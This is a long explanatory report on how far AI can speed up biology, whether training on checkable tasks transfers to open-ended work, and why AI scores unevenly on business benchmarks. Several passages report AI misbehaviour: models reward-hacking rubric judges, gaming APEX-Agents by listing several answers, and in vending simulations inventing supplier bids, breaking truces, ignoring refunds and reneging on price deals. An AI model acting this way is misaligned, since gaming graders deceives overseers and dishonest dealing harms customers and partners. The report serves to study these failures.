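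Zitnik and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems for biomedicine must learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. This is harder because scientists often don't publish failed experiments. Gottweis and colleagues list this lack of negative results among the weaknesses of Co-Scientist, which may suggest an idea that several laboratories have already tried and dropped. A database that includes failures, like the one at Chalmers, would help if many laboratories shared it.

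Some biology experiments take much longer than others. Twenty-hour yeast cultures would allow about 438 rounds a year if the robots never stopped and everything else took no time, while a six-month mouse study allows two.

### The limit on total speed-up

AI can make part of a project much faster without speeding up the whole by much. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 70 for experiments and 30 for reading, planning and data analysis. If AI does the non-experimental work ten times faster, those 30 weeks become three. The project then takes 73 weeks, which is 100 / 73 ≈ 1.37 times faster.

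In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The figures here are illustrations, since nobody has good measurements of p for biology as a whole:

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Limit if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
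| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

In the first row, even an infinitely fast AI would hardly do better than one ten times faster. Increasing the share can help more, for example by having robots run experiments at night.

The formula assumes that the laboratory does the same work as before, but AI might also help it avoid bad projects. If better hypotheses raised the success rate from one project in ten to one in five, that doubling and the 1.37-fold speed-up would together give the laboratory about 2.7 times as many successes a year, even though each project would still take 73 weeks.

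### Could biology become ten times faster?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best-known case for a large acceleration, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. By the formula above, this tenfold speed-up would be impossible if work that now takes more than 10% of the time got no faster. If that share were 5%, the rest of the work would have to go 19 times faster.

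Amodei knew that cells and animals can't be hurried, but he argued that AI would do much more than analyse data. It would choose the experiments, direct the people or robots who carry them out, and invent new methods. He thought that a few inventions, such as CRISPR gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that AI could produce many more of them. A new method can turn a year of work into a week, so the slow part of the formula changes too.

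Others have since made similar predictions. Ross King, who built Adam and led the yeast project, expects autonomous laboratories to investigate biological systems much faster than is possible today (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Sisson, "I don't think people know what's about to hit them."

Some evidence also suggests that biologists lose years before experiments start. Ghareeb and colleagues list drugs whose new use someone could have worked out much earlier from published facts. The delay was about ten years for a cancer drug that protects hearing and 22 years for ketamine as a treatment for depression. They chose these examples to make their point, so the usual delay may be shorter. But Robin and Co-Scientist are best at finding such connections, and this needs no new laboratory methods.

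Sceptics reply that most of the time and money goes into later stages. *Put the Lab in the Loop* notes that developing a drug in the United States takes more than a decade and costs over $1 billion, and only about 50 new drugs a year win approval. An AI that saves a year at the start of that process is useful but doesn't make medicine ten times faster.

The sceptics' other main argument is that disease models are poor. A test in cells, like any other checker, has a false acceptance rate. Suppose one candidate drug in 100 would help patients, and a cell test passes 80% of the helpful drugs and 20% of the useless ones. Only about 4% of the drugs that pass would help patients. If AI supplies ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the share stays at 4%, and ten times as many useless drugs go on to tests in animals and people.

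If AI raised the share of helpful drugs among the candidates from one in 100 to one in 20, about 17% of those that pass would help. So it matters whether Co-Scientist and Robin make better suggestions than an expert, but the published tests are too small to tell.

More effective drugs could also shorten trials, as Amodei argued. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of two groups, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. That is 256 per group at d = 0.25 and 64 at d = 0.5. If doctors can recruit 20 patients a month, enrolment would take about 26 months for the weaker drug and six for the stronger.

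But if the trial has to follow each patient's eyesight for two years, the totals are 50 months and 30 months. A drug that works twice as well therefore produces an answer about 1.6 times as fast. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting to see whether patients go blind, and AI can't speed that up.

The sceptics seem to be right about treatments for diseases that progress slowly, at least for now. The case for a large acceleration is stronger in basic research on yeast, bacteria and cells, where an experiment takes a day or two and robots can do most of the lab work. For a similar acceleration in medicine, doctors would need an early measurement, such as a change in the retina after three months, that reliably predicts who will still be able to see years later. AI might well find a candidate measurement in existing patient records, but researchers would have to follow patients for years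 to show that it is reliable.

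## Does training on checkable tasks improve performance on open-ended ones?

If training on mathematics also made models better at open-ended work, developers could use fewer slow checks, such as wet-lab experiments. Studies of small models suggest that it does help, but that the gains level off well below what direct training on open-ended tasks achieves. Developers have therefore tried several substitutes for a checker. These also help, but models can learn to exploit some of them.

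### Training on mathematics and training on chat

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yin and colleagues, which also found that a reward model can partly replace an answer key in mathematics. Each run trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same method on 5,000 prompts. The runs differed only in the source of the prompts and the kind of reward.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from a mix of subjects, or open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a checker with the known answers or from a reward model that scored the whole response. The chat requests have no known answer, so only the reward model could score them.

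The table shows the results on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AlpacaEval (805 open-ended instructions). For AlpacaEval, another language model compares each response with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
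| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Mixed subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a checker raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, so training on checkable tasks can improve performance on open-ended ones. But the score had already reached 27.2 a third of the way through training, and it rose less than three points in the remaining two thirds. The chat run went from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same period. Using more checkable questions also made little difference. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3.

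Chat training transferred to mathematics much better than mathematics training transferred to chat. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, yet chat training nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500. Mathematics training with a checker had a clearer advantage on harder competition problems, scoring 14.3 compared with 11.7 for chat training.

A likely reason for the plateau is that the checker scores only the final answer. A clear explanation and a rambling one get the same reward if both end in the right number, so training doesn't favour the clear one. A reward model can favour it, but only if the prompts allow responses to differ. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval for mathematics prompts and 12.7 for mixed subjects.

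Some of the transfer may also come from learning to finish an answer, which helps on every kind of task, rather than from better reasoning. The untrained model was a raw text predictor, and on another chat test about a quarter of its responses ran into the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. When the team repeated the experiment on a Llama model that already followed instructions, mathematics training with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

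The basic pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the AlpacaEval scores were 35.6 for mathematics and 63.6 for chat. It also held with a different judge, although that judge gave all the models much lower scores.

These are still small models writing single replies, without extended reasoning or tools. AI models also judged the responses, and a reward model trained on human preferences may favor some of the same qualities as those judges, so chat training may have partly prepared the models for this particular test. Answering a question about hotels well is also very different from choosing a good research question.

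### Transfer between checkable subjects

Transfer between subjects is uneven even when every task has a checker. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested it on all six. The table compares the gain from training on the tested subject with the largest gain from training on any other subject.

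| Tested subject | Gain from its own problems (points) | Largest gain from another subject (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 16.5 (science) |
| Code | 9.3 | 6.8 (logic) |
| Science | 3.7 | 7.7 (simulation) |
| Logic | 25.4 | 4.4 (simulation) |
| Simulation (predicting what a program does) | 8.0 | 2.5 (tables) |
| Questions about tables | 23.2 | 8.7 (simulation) |

Performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training in almost any domain, while the other three domains, including logic, mostly needed training on their own tasks. One of the logic tests used puzzles in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. The model solved 4.1% of these both before and after training on mathematics, but 42.2% after training on logic.

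Cheng and colleagues suggest that models were originally trained on so much text about mathematics, code and science that later training on any subject can bring out skills they already have in these fields, while less familiar subjects require new skills. If this is right, training on checkable tasks should help most with open-ended tasks that people often write about.

Chat training may have improved mathematics partly because both main experiments used Qwen models, whose mathematics scores are easy to raise. Earlier researchers had raised them with random or even wrong rewards, which worked much less well on other models. In the Llama runs, chat and mathematics training again had similar effects on MATH500, but both raised scores by less than four points.

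Training on harder problems can make transfer worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range, it scored 5.9 points higher on a hard competition but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Training on all six subjects together avoided most of these trade-offs and did about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone.

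### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Developers can also train a model to imitate worked solutions, which is known as supervised fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning in 2025, using an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), they concluded that models trained by imitation tend to memorise their examples, while those trained by reinforcement learning generalise.

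*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average mathematics score from 27.7 to 53.8, and the better of two imitation runs reached 49.8. But on four tests of other abilities, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7 to 53.2, while the imitation runs lowered it to 21.1 and 29.0.

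Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the conversational questions. The instruction-following score hardly changed, rising from 69.2 to 70.0. The main advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore be that it does less damage to existing skills. It also changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did.

The comparison may have favored reinforcement learning, however. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem, while imitation often uses one correct solution. They trained by imitation on as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000. Imitation then did as well as reinforcement learning on reasoning tests outside mathematics, and did better with the best mixture of sources.

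About 98,000 of those solutions had wrong final answers, but including them helped, perhaps because many of their steps were right. The larger collection also contained more of the rare solution methods, and the model used these methods more often on other subjects.

This makes the old slogan about memorising look too simple, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. In the best mixture, 90% of the solutions came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that imitation training first improves reasoning on unfamiliar tasks but erodes it if it continues, and that later reinforcement learning restores most of what the model lost.

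### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Training an agent on one kind of task can weaken skills it already had. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four text-based environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, and simulations of a household and a science laboratory. In early experiments, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environment rose.

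Superficial similarity between tasks was a poor guide to how well training transferred. The box puzzle prepared the agent for the laboratory better than the household did, even though the household and the laboratory involve similar actions, such as picking things up and opening containers. The researchers think this is because the puzzle requires more planning and gives the agent more information to sort through. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training made it more robust in other environments, as did having it reason step by step.

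All four environments check automatically whether the agent succeeded, so this experiment doesn't test transfer to open-ended work. It does suggest that training a general agent on a narrow set of checkable tasks is risky. Nobody seems to have published a comparable controlled experiment on the largest models, which developers train on a much wider range of tasks.

### Rubrics

If transfer isn't enough, developers need a reward for the open-ended task itself. A common choice is a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular prompt. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 1.0 for warning about bleeding, 0.7 for advising the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and 0.3 for explaining the cause. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets. An answer with the warning and the explanation but no advice gets

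(1.0 + 0.3) / (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.65.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. In their most successful version, the judge gave a single mark based on the whole rubric instead of adding up points. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, for which doctors had written the scoring criteria.

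| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from the reference answer, so this training still needs a source of expert knowledge. A judge that was simply shown a reference answer did nearly as well as a rubric written without one.

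These gains may also be overstated. GPT-4o-mini both judged answers during training and graded the main results, so the trained model may have learned to give answers that this judge wrongly accepts. That can't explain all of the gains, because rubric training also beat simple marks by up to 7%, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions.

A later experiment, by a team that included several of the same researchers, showed that the worry was justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) again used GPT-4o-mini to give rewards, but had three stronger models check its decisions. At regular intervals during training, they looked at the criteria for which the trained model had just started to get credit. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In a typical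 mistake, GPT-4o-mini gave full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

A better judge reduced the share to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But the rubric was also a problem. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate.

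About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including required content, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is probably hard to fix completely, because an expert can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer could go wrong.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. It also describes a warning sign, in which the training judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's scores fall. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't cause that pattern. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which combining rewards from a checker for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better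 than using either alone.

### A critic that looks for one mistake

Checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by training two models, a writer and a critic, against each other. The writer produces a short biography, and the critic picks out one claim that is likely to be false. An external program then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed.

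This works because an answer is entirely correct only if its weakest claim is correct, so a critic that reliably finds that claim makes the other checks unnecessary. For eight-sentence biographies, the method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks, and an ordinary reward model reached 72.3%.

Both the lookup and the critic have to be good. When the team replaced the lookup results with random ones, a smaller model ended up slightly less accurate than before training. When they froze the critic, the writer learned to avoid the mistakes the critic usually caught by including fewer facts. The average biography then had 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a critic that kept learning. The share of facts that were correct was slightly higher with the frozen critic (82.5% against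 81.7%), so that headline score alone would not have revealed the drop in the number of correct facts.

The method also requires checkable claims. It can make a biography more accurate, but it can't measure whether the writer chose the facts that matter about a person's life.

### Reference answers and multiple choice

Some tasks have a known good answer, but no simple program can recognise every correct version of it. For these tasks, VeriFree and RLPR reward a line of reasoning according to the probability that the model itself then assigns to the reference answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* that this suits subjects such as physics and economics, where answers are short and well defined. It fails for creative writing, because an excellent story may look nothing like the reference.

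One method turns writing tasks into multiple-choice questions. The model sees a request and two responses and has to pick the one that was preferred when the data was collected, which a simple program can check. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way gained an average of 6.0 points across eight open-ended tests. But half of its training still used a reward model, and training with the reward model alone gained 3.6 points, so the multiple-choice questions may account for only about 2.4 points.

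The model's choice can be checked exactly against the "correct" option, but that option still reflects the preferences of the people or models that picked it. If they favored long, flattering responses, the model being trained learns to favor them too.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) avoids preferences by turning open-ended tasks into a game. The software secretly makes one player the spy, and the players vote on who it is. Since the software assigned the role, it can check every vote. Players also earn more if fewer others suspect them, which is a weakness because a response can avoid suspicion without being good.

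### Judging in hindsight

Spotting a mistake afterward is often easier than writing a rule for it in advance. In a conference talk, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) recommends having several models read records of an agent's actions and look for mistakes they agree on. Developers can turn those mistakes into rubric questions, which take fewer resources to apply to later attempts.

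Developers can also make training tasks by working backwards from problems that have already been solved. For example, they can take a finished change to a program, remove part of it and train a model to restore the missing code. The original shows that a solution exists, and its tests can check new attempts.

Brown gives no measurement of the gain from judging in hindsight, so the method is hard to compare with the others. Hindsight can also reward luck. A company may enter a market for bad reasons and succeed because a competitor went bankrupt, and a model trained on that outcome would learn to repeat the bad reasoning. Averaging over many cases would help, but there won't be many if each takes eight years. Several models may also agree on a mistake because they share a blind spot.

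These difficulties are worse for agents, whose work can involve hundreds of steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that judging what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle to training than the agent's limited ability.

### Is there a barrier?

If careful reasoning is a general skill, training on checkable tasks should also improve performance on open-ended ones, though by less. A competing view is that this training stops helping beyond some point because it never rewards the qualities that open-ended work needs.

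In an online comment, Jacob Pfau suggests measuring how well training carries over by how many times more examples a model needs if it trains on a nearby checkable task instead of the open-ended task itself. Pfau guesses three to ten times, for instance if a model practises olympiad problems and then has to judge which of two proofs is clearer. He treats a factor of ten or more as a sign of a barrier, but adds that the factor isn't really constant, because practice on one narrow subject has diminishing returns.

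The experiment by Yin and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many checkable questions it takes to match one chat prompt. Training on 1,000 chat prompts produced an AlpacaEval score of 34.8, and training on 5,000 mixed-subject questions with a checker produced 35.1. That is about five checkable questions per chat prompt, which is within Pfau's range. But training on 3,000 chat prompts produced 46.4, and General-Reasoner scored well below that with about 230,000 checkable questions. Matching the higher score would therefore take more than about 77 checkable questions per chat prompt, and perhaps no number would be enough.

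This result isn't a fair test of Pfau's guess, even though it looks like evidence of a barrier. Science questions and casual chat aren't neighbouring tasks, General-Reasoner was trained differently, and the chat-trained models had already been trained to score well with a judge.

A better test would use two closely related tasks, such as proving theorems in Lean and writing proofs that mathematicians find clear. Researchers would start from a model that already follows instructions, so that learning to finish an answer didn't count as transfer. They would train copies of it on increasing amounts of one task or the other, and mathematicians would grade the proofs without knowing which copy wrote each one. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment on larger models.

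If the Lean-trained copies kept improving but needed, say, six times as many examples as the other copies to reach each level of clarity, there would be no barrier. If they stopped improving at a level that the other copies easily passed, there would be a barrier, at least for that pair of tasks. It would also matter whether larger models got further before they stopped.

The plateau matters more than the factor of ten because checkable examples are cheap. If a Lean check costs one cent and a mathematician's grade costs $20, training in Lean would be cheaper even if it took 1,000 times as many examples. But more Lean problems won't help once the scores stop rising.

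## Why do strong results in coding and mathematics carry over unevenly to business work?

In the September 2026 launch results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems with checkable answers. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. OpenAI's previous model had scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, so business skills are improving quickly too, but from a much lower level.

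As with biology, a common explanation is that business work is harder to check than coding or mathematics. ICLR's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a talk by the data company Scale AI, calls this difference "verification asymmetry". It is probably part of the answer, but AI now scores high on some business tests that need expert judges and low on others, so something else must matter too.

### What makes business work messy

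Matching invoices is among the most clear-cut office tasks. A clerk compares an order, a delivery record and a bill. If the company ordered 40 boxes at $12 each, received 38 and was billed for 40, the bill is $24 too high. A program can check this, and a mistake is easy to correct the next month.

Now suppose the same company is deciding whether to start selling in Brazil. Its directors may not have said what they want. If one hopes for fast growth and another for a steady dividend, they can disagree about whether the same plan succeeded. Some important facts are also not written down. For example, the head of sales may know that the best local distributor is about to retire, but has never recorded it because nobody asked.

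Other people also react to the decision. If the company enters at $10 a box, a competitor may cut its price to $9, and acting on the sales forecast has then made it wrong. Some steps, such as signing a five-year lease, are hard to undo, so the company can't try 300 plans and keep the best. The results also come late. The corporate ventures Biggadike studied took an average of about eight years to become profitable. The Brazil decision therefore has almost none of the properties Wei lists for easily checked tasks, whereas invoice matching has most of them.

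Most jobs mix checkable and open-ended work. A clerk checking an invoice may hear by phone that the last two boxes of the order will arrive on Tuesday, and then has to decide whether to pay in full to stay on good terms with the supplier. An AI system that handles 95 invoices out of 100 may leave the five that required most of the clerk's thinking.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to prepare a price quotation, from reading the customer's request to sending the document. If each step has a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

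0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%.

Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks:

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Checking each step helps just as much. If the checks catch nine errors in ten and the agent fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the agent gets all 20 steps right 94% of the time. Programmers have many such checks, because code that doesn't run or fails a test produces an error message straight away. A wrong discount in a price quotation produces no such message, so it goes unnoticed until somebody complains.

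The calculation is too pessimistic for work where small errors, such as a misspelt name in an internal note, rarely ruin a project. The calculation also implies that longer jobs should fail more often, which isn't always true. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, did not fall as the time a human professional needed went up. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The length of a job in human hours is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it. This is consistent with the calculation, since a job that takes a person 30 hours may need few steps from an AI.

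### Three tests of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which include preparing a quote for medical equipment and compiling an insurance report. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

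*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. One asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent in the original test succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

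*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests AI on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals built 33 simulated workplaces full of files and wrote 480 tasks for them, such as working out whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. An AI model grades each answer against a list of criteria.

| Test | Average time for a professional | First best score | Newest best score |
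|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 47.6% (2025) | 88.3% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 23% to 27%, depending on the job (January 2026) | 84.2% (November 2026) |

The newest GDPval and APEX-Agents scores come from *APEX Benchmarks* by Mercor, the company that created APEX-Agents and also sells professional tasks for training AI models. Mercor ran GDPval itself on 213 of the public tasks, so its score may not be comparable with OpenAI's figures. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the best GDPval score they found in February was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro.

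The rise on APEX-Agents is also hard to measure exactly because Mercor rewrote the test in September and has used two kinds of score. One counts only tasks where an answer meets every criterion. The other, which Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes as the main one for ranking models, is the average share of criteria met. An answer that meets four of five criteria scores 0% on the first and 80% on the second. Even so, the improvement in ten months is too large for these changes to explain fully.

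### Why the scores differ so much

The messiness of real work can't be the main reason for the gap between 88% and 16%, because both tests leave out most of it. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the request and excludes tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with a client or waiting for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. In both tests, and in APEX-Agents, the model gets one request, which doesn't change partway through, and submits one piece of work.

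The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, while Brand and Burnham point out that Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) favours projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening. The RLI therefore includes a lot of animation, design and architecture, and current models are weaker with images and sound than with text. In the RLI's early analysis of failed projects, about 46% had amateurish work and 36% were incomplete, with some in both groups.

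In a July example from the Center for AI Safety, AI models had to redesign an engagement ring with a different stone and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures. Claude Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the small metal claws that hold the stone were still crude. A client would notice this at once, and a better written explanation wouldn't help.

Early results on the Remote Labor Index may also have understated what the models could do. Brand and Burnham note that the original runs had a one-hour limit and few of the right programs installed. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% even after the developers extended the time limit and added software. Better tools alone therefore don't explain the later rise to 15.8%.

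The three tests also have different standards. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and each comparison took them over an hour. Grading is quicker than doing the work, which takes seven hours, but it is slower and noisier than checking a proof in Lean. The Remote Labor Index reports agreement of about 94%, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading because nearly all the early projects failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time.

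APEX-Agents had a different problem. In July, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer (*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026). For instance, a model might give a banker three valuations of the same company, and the judge would accept the list because it included the right figure. The revised test gives no credit for such lists, and the best model on it, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 68.6% of tasks on a single attempt.

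An AI judge can also become less accurate as the models it judges improve. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human decisions on older models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. One likely reason is that a convincing picture can hide bad work. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that was supposed to produce the picture was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to find this out.

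Scores can also vary widely within one profession. In Mercor's November results, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is legal work, but 27.4% on 1,749 tasks built by lawyers and graded on finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. In finance, the best score on Mercor's accounting test was 71.5%, but Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists a best pass rate of 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets. A claim that AI can do a certain percentage of legal or financial work therefore means little unless readers know the tasks and the pass mark.

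### Shops run by AI

Running a shop involves more of the complications of business, because suppliers and customers react and early mistakes affect what happens later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent manages a simulated vending machine. In one run, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business was closing. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging fees, so the agent sent an "emergency" email about unauthorised charges. None of the steps was difficult, but each one built on an earlier mistake.

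The newer version is harder. It lasts for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the amount of money at the end, so the task is messy but its result is easy to check. Models have improved at it. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

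The final balance is easy to check, but a higher one doesn't always mean a better manager. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set its record while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. A real shop that did this could lose its customers or end up in court, but the balance doesn't include those costs. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but made less money. The models differ in other ways too, so honesty may not be the reason it earned less.

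Ordinary software can still beat language models at the more routine parts of business work. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for controlling stock.

AI agents have run real shops less successfully than simulated ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. Claude sold some items for less than they cost, and employees talked it into discounts. Futurism reports that in a similar experiment at a newspaper's offices, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

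By April 2026 Andon Labs had opened a real shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need, including one for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Human employees greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

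Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because there is no identical shop with a human manager to compare it with. Andon Labs has since used agents to run cafés, and Fortune (2026) reports that one agent hired a barista after screening applications and interviewing candidates by phone. That is impressive administration, but it will take longer to learn whether the agent chose well.

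### The same gap within coding

Coding is the usual example of a checkable task, but professional programmers must also meet standards that no test covers. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has studied the gap between passing tests and meeting those standards in several ways.

In its 2025 study of how long a task AI agents can complete, METR scored software and AI research tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. A task got a point for each kind it had, such as a mistake being potentially irreversible or the situation changing while the agent worked. Tasks averaged only about three points, and none had more than eight. With each extra point, the success rate fell by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. But models improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, at least within this fairly tidy range.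 The Brazil decision would score far above that range.

METR also checked whether code that passes tests is good enough for a project to accept. In 2025 it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use without changes. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few tests and untidy code.

In a larger study in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The four maintainers also rejected about a third of the original human-written changes, which the projects had accepted, and the estimate allows for this. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because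 they had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again.

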